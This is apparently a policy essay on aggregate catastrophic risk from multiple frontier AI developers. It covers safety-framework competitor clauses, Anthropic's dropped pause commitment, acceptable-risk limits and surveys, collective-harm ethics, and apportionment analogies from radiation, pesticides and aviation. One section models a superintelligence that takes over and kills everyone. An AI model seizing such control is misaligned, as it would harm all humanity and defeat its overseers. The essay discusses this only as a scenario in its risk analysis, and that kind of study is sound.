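OpenAI's clause is stricter because it requires rigorous confirmation of what the competitor has done. Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer could provide that confirmation. The developer would have to establish how capable the competitor's model is, how good its safeguards are, and whether weakening the developer's own safeguards would raise the total risk. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, and developers struggle to measure even their own. A developer under commercial pressure may also be inclined to underestimate a competitor's safeguards.

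Even perfect information wouldn't make the clause safe in every case. In the earlier misuse example, four developers' safeguards stopped 99% of malicious users and the fifth's stopped 80%. If the four weakened theirs to stop only 81%, they would still be more protective than the fifth.

| What malicious users do | Share who get help before the cut | Share who get help after the cut |
|---|---|---|
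| Each goes to the least protected model | 20% | 20% |
| Each picks one model at random | 4.8% | 19% |
| Each tries all five, and the safeguards fail independently | 23% | 66% |

Total risk stays the same only if malicious users already know which model is least protected and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues question both conditions. They also think models with different strengths can probably do more harm together than any one of them alone. The argument is even weaker for accidents, such as harmful medical advice, because the number of people exposed grows with every developer that relaxes its safeguards.

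These clauses can change quickly. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and the September version dropped that sentence. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework, so its clause on competitors may be changed or removed.

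The EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, calls for them to set measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and decide whether to proceed based on whether the risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Williams and colleagues read the Code as allowing developers to compare their own models with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect them from theft. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. They find it less clear whether the Code allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

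### Anthropic's case for continuing

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Its defence can be written as three premises.

1. The total risk depends on the actions of all developers.
2. If one developer pauses alone, the total may not fall.
3. A careful developer that stays at the frontier may reduce the total.

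On this view, a careful developer should therefore not promise to stop whenever its own absolute risk is too high. If the last premise is true, the careful developer's marginal risk is negative rather than merely small, because the world is safer with the developer than without it.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. It said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation, and that some safeguards planned for later models were very hard for a company to achieve alone. One example was protection against theft by the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

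Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy but speaks only for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a developer that paused at this point would seem to be raising a false alarm.

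He also reports that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find in Anthropic's risk assessments that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a costly pause with, in his view, little public benefit. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, however.

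This is some of the best evidence that a strict limit can push risk estimates down, because it comes from someone who worked under one. He did have a stake in the argument, since he was defending a change that freed his employer from a burdensome commitment. But the problem he describes is real, and an honest report of a high risk may be more useful to the public than a biased finding that the risk is within the limit.

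Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, come to a similar view after an initially negative reaction. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and then used this clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better to admit that a commitment won't hold than to keep it in the policy. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

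### Whether a lone pause lowers the total

Each developer's contribution matters, even though the total risk depends on all of them. In the running example, with five independent risks of 0.9%, one developer's pause would cut the total from 4.4% to 3.6% a year, or by about a fifth, even if the other four changed nothing.

The claim that a pause by one developer may not help is strongest for misuse, because attackers can switch to another developer's model. It is weaker when the developer that pauses has the most capable model. Attackers must then use less capable models until a competitor catches up, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

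Much also depends on how competitors react. Karnofsky believes that some developers not far behind the frontier would treat a lone pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma also welcomes the chance to exploit someone who cooperates, so the comparison fails only if those developers would prefer racing even to a pause that everyone joined. If they would, agreement among developers is much less likely and a government would have to impose the pause.

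Karnofsky and Williams and Freund also disagree about how the public would react to a pause. Karnofsky expected a lone pause in the politics of early 2026 to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" while helping competitors raise money and recruit staff. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted wider action. Karnofsky objects to promising a pause in advance, but he does not rule one out in other circumstances.

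He also predicted that no frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. That August, OpenAI paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The pause was short and followed the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI had also found that its Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, so the episode counts somewhat against the prediction. Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced in November, shows at least that a leading developer can consider it worthwhile to pause alone.

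According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. That is a good argument for common rules. It doesn't show that the pause failed to reduce risk, because the public can become safer even when a developer falls behind.

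The benefit of keeping a careful developer at the frontier has to outweigh the risk the developer adds. In the running example, if the other four each ran a risk of about 1.1%, they would produce the same 4.4% total without it. Its presence therefore helps only if its research, example and advocacy cut the risk at each of the others by more than a fifth.

There is some evidence of such influence. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some developers introduced similar filters against biological weapons. But adopting a written framework does not necessarily lower risk, and influence can also raise it. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without matching its new disclosures. A strong competitor can also make the others hurry,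 as in the race model described earlier.

Any developer can make this argument about itself. If five developers each believe they are more careful than the rest, all five will continue, and at least four of them must be wrong. The argument would be much more convincing if an outsider, rather than the developer itself, judged who is careful.

### The size of one developer's share

Another objection to marginal reasoning is that people don't normally accept it as an excuse for endangering others. They would not excuse a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of releasing a pandemic virus just because a second laboratory was equally careless. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

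Some industries compare new risks with existing ones. A principle in European transport requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This holds newcomers to a good standard, whereas a clause about careless competitors lets developers move towards a bad one. If several laboratories already work with the same virus, people may regard one more as a small added risk, but those laboratories operate under strict public oversight.

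The law does not always excuse a party because its own precautions would have made no difference. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that its precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

There are only about three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. If they contribute equally, each one's share is between a third and a tenth of the total risk. When the danger is human extinction, even a tenth of an unacceptable risk is unlikely to be acceptable.

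This simple division can greatly overstate how much risk one more developer adds when the risks are large. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The first to succeed determines the outcome for everyone, because its system prevents any later one from taking over. Each developer has a 10% chance of aligning its system, which here means making it safe enough not to kill everyone.

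| Developers | Chance that somebody builds superintelligence | Chance that everyone dies | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds 2.9 points, far less than a third of the total, because the other two would probably have caused the disaster anyway. These numbers are deliberately extreme. If each developer had only a 1% chance of building superintelligence, the total would be 2.7% with three developers and 1.8% with two. The third would then add almost a third of the total, so simple division works well when every risk is small and independent. In either case, shared flaws would reduce what the third developer adds.

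The extreme example is a poor defence of the third developer. At these odds, even a developer with no competitors would probably kill everyone, itself included, so all three have a strong interest in an agreement to stop. A marginal risk calculation leaves this out because it takes the other two developers' decisions as fixed.

It also leaves most of the risk unassigned. Given the other two, each of the three developers adds only 2.9 points, for a total of 8.6. But if all three stopped, the risk would fall by 89.3 points, so about 81 points are not attributed to any developer.

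## What total risk is acceptable and who answers for the excess

The 2% total limit in the running example is invented. Regulators of older hazards have had to choose real limits, and many set one limit on the risk an activity poses to a single person and another on the risk that it causes an event that kills many people.

### The risk to one person and the risk of a disaster

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies because of an activity. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills a group of people. Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of it. The deaths might come separately, about one every thousand years, or a single explosion might kill all 1,000 neighbours about once every million years. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but many regulators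 set a separate limit for accidents like the explosion.

Limits on individual risk are fairly uniform. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators use one in a million per year, possibly because they copied each other. Limits on societal risk vary much more. For an event with 1,000 deaths, a 2020 survey by Sandia National Laboratories found acceptable levels from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The most lenient are British limits for transporting dangerous substances, which treat anything above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The strictest are Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, where the unacceptable range starts at 1 in a billion. The British thresholds for acceptable and unacceptable risk are each 100,000 times as high as the Swiss ones. Some of the gap may exist because the limits apply to different units, such as a transport route or a tunnel.

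Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than the number of deaths alone would require. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 people is a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, and the limit falls with the square of the death toll. The yearly limit is therefore 1 in 10 million for an accident that kills 100 people and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000.

For frontier AI, a limit on individual risk would permit almost anything short of extinction. In the running example, the five developers together have a 4.4% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed 100,000 people, who could be anywhere in the world, the average person's risk would be about 1 in 1.8 million per year. That is well below the usual limit on individual risk, even though the developers would cause such a catastrophe about every 22 years on average. British regulators would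 not accept an event that killed 1,000 people once in 10,000 years. A total limit for AI therefore has to limit societal risk.

### Limits proposed for AI catastrophes

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he puts at 1 in 10 million per year. He concludes that the acceptable chance of human extinction is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, and that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Both ends of that range imply a present risk of about 0.1% a year. This roughly matches the lowest estimate the article reports from technology executives, 10%, if that risk is spread over a century.

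Russell's limit allows far more expected harm than the nuclear limit does. Suppose a meltdown kills 1,000 people. Extinction would kill about eight million times as many, so matching the nuclear limit's expected deaths would require a limit of about 1 in 80 trillion per year. Nobody could show that an AI system met that limit, or even Russell's, when estimates of much larger risks can be wrong by a factor of three or more. A limit this low mainly serves to require a different kind of evidence, such as a proof that a system cannot act outside set bounds.

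*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying high-risk AI systems, notes that no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rates it would accept. Aviation regulators could draw on a long record of accidents and on agreement among experts. Many uses of AI have neither, so the paper argues that public deliberation would have to create a consensus.

Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to choose an acceptable level of risk. Regulators can look at the risks people already take, copy another industry's limit, or weigh costs against benefits. Everyday risks are a poor guide because drivers choose to drive and benefit from the trip, while the victim of an AI-assisted epidemic may never have used AI. Copying another industry's limit is easier, but frontier AI has no obvious counterpart, whereas US nuclear regulators could compare nuclear power with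 coal.

Maritime regulators have tried the third method. They used aviation to estimate how much benefit society requires for each expected death, with airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of AI's benefit, such as basic scientific advances. It could also overstate the benefit, because a developer earns revenue from customers it takes from rivals.

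Many industries set a level above which a risk is unacceptable, and still require operators to make risks below it "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators may stop adding precautions only when the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. If this principle applied to AI, two developers at 0.9% each would be within the 2% total limit, but either would still have to cut its risk to 0.3% if it could do so cheaply. Critics say the principle is vague and can hold back innovation.

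### What the public would accept

Survey evidence suggests that many people would accept far less risk than 2% a year. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. At 2% a year, the combined risk from developers would reach 1% in six months. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

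The survey's best-known result is harder to use. Ninety-four per cent of respondents expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. That figure is an individual's risk per flight, which does not translate into a yearly chance of a disaster that kills thousands. The result is better evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe than that they endorse a particular number. Noetel, who conducted the survey, argues for stronger regulation in the same article.

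US national security professionals gave a less detailed but comparable answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 of them, surveyed between April and July 2026. Of these, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. A 5% chance over that period is about 0.2% a year. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable, which the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes as the level at which they would still push to maintain US leadership in AI. The published summaries do not give that level, so the result cannot be turned into a total limit. It does show that people inside the security establishment, who might be expected to put the race first, often think the risk is already too high.

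Other results point the other way. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of its potential benefits. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of US registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some who thought extinction likely may not have named AI because they doubt that politicians can do anything about it, and others may not have meant their answer about extinction very seriously.

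The form of the question can also affect answers more than people's real opinions do. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". A regulator could not use such answers to choose between a limit of 1 in a thousand and 1 in a million. Choices between described outcomes, such as whether to accept a ten-year delay in return for a tenfold cut in risk, are probably more reliable, because respondents can see what they would give up.

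### Whether benefits justify the total

A limit on risk alone does not account for benefits. A defender of the industry could argue that if every developer's benefits exceed its expected harm, then the combined benefits must exceed the combined harm, so the total risk is justified even if it is above some limit.

This follows only if benefits add up as risks do. They may not, because several developers often sell similar models to the same customers. In the next example, with invented units, benefits overlap but risks add. Each developer causes an expected harm of 10.

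| Developers | Total benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit | Change from adding the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | +90 |
| 2 | 120 | 20 | 100 | +10 |
| 3 | 125 | 30 | 95 | −5 |
| 4 | 127 | 40 | 87 | −8 |

An assessor who examined any of the four developers alone would find a benefit of 100 and a harm of 10, and would approve it. Four such assessments add up to a net benefit of 360, but the true figure is 87. The public is best off with two developers, and adding the third and fourth reduces the net benefit.

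Four developers still produce more total benefit than total harm, 127 against 40, so comparing those totals would not reveal the problem either. The relevant comparison is between their net benefit of 87 and the net benefit of 100 that the public could have had from two developers.

More than two developers would enter the market. Suppose the developers divide the benefit equally as revenue. The fourth developer then earns about 32, of which only 2 is new benefit to society and the other 30 comes from its rivals' customers. Even if a law made it pay for its expected harm of 10, it would still gain by entering, unless its other costs were high. Economists call this effect business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, showed that it can lead too many businesses to enter a market even when they impose no risk on anyone. They also showed that too few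 can enter when each newcomer offers something different.

That exception is one of three cases where the benefits argument succeeds. If the third developer added 40 instead of 5 by specialising in medical research that the others neglected, the net benefit with three developers would be 130, and the third would be well worth its risk.

Competition could also make the other developers safer. If customers began to choose models partly on their safety record, and the third developer's arrival cut each developer's expected harm from 10 to 6, the net benefit would be 107. The third developer would be justified if expected harm fell below about 8.3 each. The race model described earlier gives a reason to expect the opposite, so a developer that relies on this argument should be able to point to safeguards that its rivals adopted because of its arrival.

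Finally, AI could lower risks that have other causes. A model that sped up vaccine development might reduce the expected harm from natural epidemics by 8, which would raise the net benefit with three developers to 103. But the overlap problem applies here too, because the third developer deserves credit only for vaccines that the first two would not have delivered. Defences may also arrive later than attacks. Of the 42 experts who answered the Institute for Security and Technology's questions on cybersecurity, 81% thought it very likely that all defensive capabilities would improve, but 57% expected AI to favour attackers in the near term.

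Benefits can justify a higher total limit, but the case has to be made for all the developers together and for what each additional developer adds. Koessler and colleagues would count benefits when a threshold is set, while guidance from other industries often rules them out later as a reason to exceed it. If every developer could argue for a higher limit using its own estimate of its benefits, overlapping benefits would be counted several times.

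A net figure also cannot settle whether benefits and harms are distributed fairly. A benefit of 120 may go mostly to developers and their customers, while the harm of 20 falls on people who use no AI.

### Who did wrong if everyone kept the limits

In the running example, every developer stays under its 1% limit, yet the total risk is more than twice what the public should bear. One could conclude that nobody did anything wrong. Philosophers have spent decades studying cases like this, where many people's acts add up to a harm that no single act seems to explain.

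In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that it is a mistake in "moral mathematics" to judge an act only by its own effects and ignore what it does together with other acts. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit answers that each acted wrongly, because their acts together killed him.

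Parfit's view addresses the misuse case described earlier, in which attackers need only one model, so the risk is 0.9% a year whether one developer offers a model or all five do. Each developer can say that its own release changed nothing. On Parfit's view, the release may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of releases that together endanger the public.

Another mistake Parfit identifies is giving each person credit for an equal share of what the group achieves. In his example, four people are enough to rescue 100 trapped miners, and a fifth is standing by. Each of the four can claim a share of 25 lives. But if one of them could have saved ten other people elsewhere while the fifth took her place, ten more people die because she joined the rescue. People can make the same mistake with blame. A developer that considers itself responsible for a fifth of the misuse risk might withdraw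 its model and expect the risk to fall by a fifth, when it would not fall at all.

Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances, since a small chance can still matter if many people face it or it recurs often. This is the simplest answer to the running example, where the risks are independent. If a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, each developer with a 0.9% annual risk causes 900 expected deaths a year, whatever the others do. Each developer's risk therefore makes a real difference, even though it is below the 1% limit.

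It is harder to say which developers are responsible for the excess. Only two developers at 0.9% would fit within the total limit, so three of the five would have to stop. There are ten possible groups of three, and each developer belongs to six of them. Parfit defines the group that does harm together as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by acting differently, but here more than one group fits that definition. All five developers could instead cut their risks to 0.4%, which would bring the total just under 2%. No particular developer is obliged to stop, but each can be blamed for carrying on as if only the others had to solve the problem.

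Shelly Kagan tried to explain such cases by expected effects alone. In his example from *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of each purchase is one chicken. Kagan argues that all cases of collective harm work this way, and that people who seem to make no difference are taking a chance of having a large effect.

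Under Kagan's approach, the answer in the misuse case depends on what a developer expects its rivals to do. The developer's release raises the risk only if all four rivals hold back. If each independently has a 50% chance of holding back, all four do so 1 time in 16, and the release causes about 56 expected deaths a year instead of 900. But if the developer is certain that at least one rival will go ahead, as developers often say they are, the expected effect is zero and Kagan's argument gives it no reason to hold back.

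Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan the same year in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, arguing that expected effects cannot solve the problem in general. The chance of making a difference may be too small for the size of the harm to make up for it, and in some cases there may be no definite point at which one more act triggers anything. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues instead that an act can help bring about a good result that does not depend on it, provided that the act could be part of what causes the result and that the result might still fail to happen because too few people act that way.

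On this view, a developer has a reason to hold back as long as enough others might do the same, even if it expects that holding back alone would have no effect. The reason disappears if the others are certain to continue. This view fits the misuse case better than a calculation of expected deaths does, because no developer can be certain that its rivals will never agree to stop. But it gives no way to decide how large a sacrifice one developer should make for a small chance of success.

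In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. If it were absolute, nobody could drive a car. Hansson would allow one person to expose another to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but each also gains from being able to travel. Hansson rejects the simpler rule that a risk is acceptable whenever its total benefits exceed its total harm, because that rule applies regardless of who gets the benefits.

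Hansson's test suits aggregate risk because it concerns the whole system of risks a person lives under rather than one developer's contribution. A farmer who has never used AI still faces risk from all five developers. With only two developers, cheaper medicines or better harvests might make the system worthwhile for her. If the other three add much the same risk again but almost no benefit, the system may no longer work to her advantage. She also has no say in the limits and no assurance of compensation, so it is doubtful that the system is fair. By this test, even developers that stay within their limits may be wronging her before any disaster happens.

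| Approach | Judgement when the five risks add up | Judgement when attackers need only one model |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Each developer adds a risk that it may not ignore | Each may do wrong as part of a group that does harm together |
| Kagan | Each causes 900 expected deaths a year | It depends on the chance that all the others hold back |
| Nefsky | Each makes a difference, so there is no puzzle | Each has a reason to hold back while enough others might join |
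| Hansson | The risks are wrong unless the whole system is fair and benefits those exposed | The same test applies to the shared risk |

How much blame a developer deserves also depends on who set its limit. If a regulator told five developers that 1% each was safe, the main mistake was the regulator's, and a developer that complied in good faith has a reasonable excuse. A developer that chose the 1% limit itself, knowing that four others were doing the same, does not have that excuse. It could at least have published its estimate, asked the others for theirs, and supported a common limit.

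Experts seem to divide responsibility in a similar way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts assigned most responsibility for AI risks to developers and to those who govern AI, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable.

### Who may set the total limit

Developers know the most about their models and could act fastest, but they gain from a lenient limit while other people bear most of the risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that this is why regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no evidence in OpenAI's framework that the company had consulted the public or regulators about what risk is acceptable. Public trust is also low. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, and in Noetel's Australian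 survey only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell accused large technology companies of gambling with the future of the human species.

Experts also oppose leaving the matter to developers. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society who should set thresholds of all kinds. The experts answered on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

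| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Developers alone | −1.43 |
| Developers for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and developers together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, developers, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts' strongest worry about the process was conflicts of interest, at 1.54. Many of the experts belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, so they may have favoured broad consultation more than others would. The question was about thresholds in general, and a limit on the whole industry's risk may need a different answer.

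A national regulator has legal authority, and in a democracy voters can replace the government behind it. The regulator can also combine what developers know about their models with secret intelligence about potential attackers, which no developer has. But it answers to one country's citizens, while people everywhere bear the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a US directive of June 2026 that suspended access to two of Anthropic's models for all foreign nationals. A government can evidently restrict a frontier model at short notice, but this directive restricted access by nationality, not by the total risk to the public. Australians would have no vote on a total limit set by the United States, and Australia could not easily enforce its own limit on American developers.

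An international body could in principle represent everyone at risk. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favoured internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14) and input from intergovernmental organisations (1.19). However, such a body represents governments, some of which do not represent their people. The countries that host frontier developers would also have the most to lose from a strict limit and the most power to block it. *Bounding the Black Box* gives international standards bodies such as the ISO the narrower job of turning acceptable failure rates into technical standards once a public process has set those rates.

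The people at risk have the strongest moral claim, but they need representatives because they cannot each give consent. If the limit needed everyone's agreement, one refusal would stop all frontier AI, and people not yet born could not answer. The experts rated public input at only 0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions, and some doubted that the public has enough technical knowledge. That doubt applies to estimating a risk, but deciding how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit is a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority.

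A panel of randomly chosen members of the public could hear from experts and then choose between concrete options, such as a ten-year delay or a tenfold higher risk. Elected governments could turn the panel's choices into a limit and answer for it, ideally in agreement with other countries. Developers would supply the evidence but have no vote on the limit. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level for each type of consequence, which would let the panel consider epidemics and power grid failures separately. Each level would still be a total for all developers, so somebody would have to decide how much of it each developer may use.

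## Dividing a total limit among many sources

Apportionment is the division of a total limit into developer limits. Regulators of older hazards divide limits in a similar way, and they distinguish source limits from exposure limits. A source limit caps what one source adds, such as a power plant, a pesticide or an AI developer. An exposure limit caps what a person or a population receives from all sources together. In the running example, the developer limit of 1% a year is a source limit and the total limit of 2% is an exposure limit.

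A source limit is easier to enforce than an exposure limit, because an inspector can check one plant without knowing about the others. But it keeps the public within the exposure limit only if somebody has worked out how many sources there are and how their effects combine. Radiation protection, pesticide regulation, civil aviation and spaceflight have each handled this differently.

### Radiation: one limit per person, one constraint per source

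Nearly all national rules on radiation follow the advice in ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007). ICRP, an independent body of specialists, recommends a limit on the total dose that any person may receive from regulated sources and a separate "dose constraint" for each source. Nuclear Engineering International, reporting on a draft of the recommendations, gives the public dose limit as 1 millisievert (mSv) a year and mentions an earlier proposal of 0.3 mSv for a single source. The sievert measures radiation by the harm it does to the body. ICRP estimates the risk of cancer or inherited disease at about 5% per sievert, so 1 mSv carries a risk of roughly 1 in 20,000.

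Under a constraint of 0.3 mSv per plant, a person living near three plants that each just met it would receive 0.9 mSv, which is within the limit. A fourth plant would bring the dose to 1.2 mSv, which exceeds the limit. ICRP accepts this possibility on the grounds that most people get most of their exposure from one source, so regulators can treat each source separately. That is reasonable for power plants, since few people live near four of them, but not for AI developers, who all expose the same public to risk.

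The draft would have raised the constraint for a single source to 1 mSv, the same as the limit for all sources, partly because a limit on all sources was thought less practical. Two sources could then have exposed one person to twice the limit without either exceeding its constraint. The final recommendations kept the limit on the total.

Breaking a constraint also has milder consequences than breaking the dose limit. If a source exceeds its constraint, ICRP wants somebody to investigate why, but doesn't think the breach alone should always lead to regulatory action. Below the constraint, operators still have to keep doses as low as they reasonably can. ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* explains that this duty isn't enough without a constraint, because the cheapest way to reduce the overall dose might leave a few neighbours with a very high one.

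The exposure limit has gaps. ICRP advises regulators not to add up the doses that one person receives at work, as a patient and as a member of the public. Guidance from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, lets regulators exempt a source that gives nobody more than about 0.01 mSv a year, but a hundred such sources could together bring one person to the 1 mSv limit. ICRP also warns that an operator might artificially split one source into several to avoid having to act. An AI developer could similarly move some of its models into a subsidiary and claim a second developer limit.

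### Pesticides: the risk cup

The US Congress unanimously passed the Food Quality Protection Act in 1996. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its tolerances, the maximum pesticide residues it allows on food. Consumer Reports (2013) lists three provisions that the Act introduced to protect infants and children:

- The EPA must apply an extra safety factor of up to ten.
- It must count every route by which a pesticide reaches people, which the Act calls "aggregate exposure".
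- It must add together all pesticides that harm the body through a common mechanism, which it calls "cumulative risk". This is the closest counterpart to aggregate risk from several AI developers.

The EPA compares the acceptable total to a cup that all these exposures fill. According to the National Ag Safety Database's *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup*, the agency believed that about 80% of a typical American's pesticide intake came from food and the rest from drinking water and use around the home. If the exposures exceed the acceptable total, the EPA has to lower the tolerances for food.

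Suppose a cup holds 100 units, and food already takes up 80, water 10 and household products 10. A manufacturer wants to sell the pesticide for another crop, which would add 5 units. The EPA can approve the new use only if it first frees 5 units, for example by having farmers spray less or by ending a household use.

The first group the EPA examined was the organophosphates, a class of insecticides. The EPA reports that its measures ranged from lower application rates to the complete cancellation of some uses, and that most indoor uses ended. The agency cut household uses more heavily and left more of the total limit for crops, instead of cutting every use by the same percentage. This presumably favored farmers over the makers of household insect sprays. The EPA says its measures substantially reduced the risks, but that is its assessment of its own work.

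The process was slow. EPA's *Revised OP Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2002) appeared six years after the Act, and EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006) updated it in the year by which the law required all the old tolerances to be reviewed. AI developers would release dozens of models in ten years. But the EPA assessed individual organophosphates and restricted those it found concerning before it had finished estimating the total risk, and an AI regulator could likewise begin with the riskiest models.

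Another weakness is that pesticides with different mechanisms go into different cups. A person can have several full cups at once.

### Aviation: how one in a billion was derived

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours began as a share of a larger total. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to British regulators, who started the calculation when they certified Concorde in the 1960s:

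1. They put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight-hours.
2. They estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these accidents, so all such faults together should cause fewer than one accident per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 "failure conditions" that could destroy it, such as a complete loss of flight controls.
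4. They divided the total equally, which left each failure condition one in a billion.

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different account of the second step, which shows that a total limit doesn't have to match the present level of risk. It says that faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million hours, and that regulators chose a target of one because they wanted flying to become safer.

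The weakest step is the assumption that an aircraft has 100 failure conditions. Regulators made it because adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each just at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The FAA may also accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit because it is of the right order of magnitude, so in the worst case the total could be nine times the intended level.

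The FAA checks compliance for one type of aircraft at a time, and it aims for no catastrophic failure condition ever to occur on any aircraft of that type. Suppose the whole fleet of one type flies 50 million hours before it retires. A single failure condition at the limit would probably never occur, since it has only a 5% chance of doing so over that time, but 100 of them would together cause about five accidents.

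The FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. Designers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and must check whether failures they treat as independent could share a cause. The FAA states that its numbers are not targets for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have been acceptably safe in service.

### Re-entry: a limit on each event and none on the total

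Operators leave many rocket stages in orbit and don't control where the stages eventually fall to Earth. *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (Byers, Wright and colleagues, 2022) reports that 20% to 40% of a stage's mass survives the heat of re-entry. US, French and European rules allow an uncontrolled re-entry if the chance of killing or injuring somebody is below 1 in 10,000. Like the FAA's limit for launches, this limit applies to each event separately, however many there are in a year.

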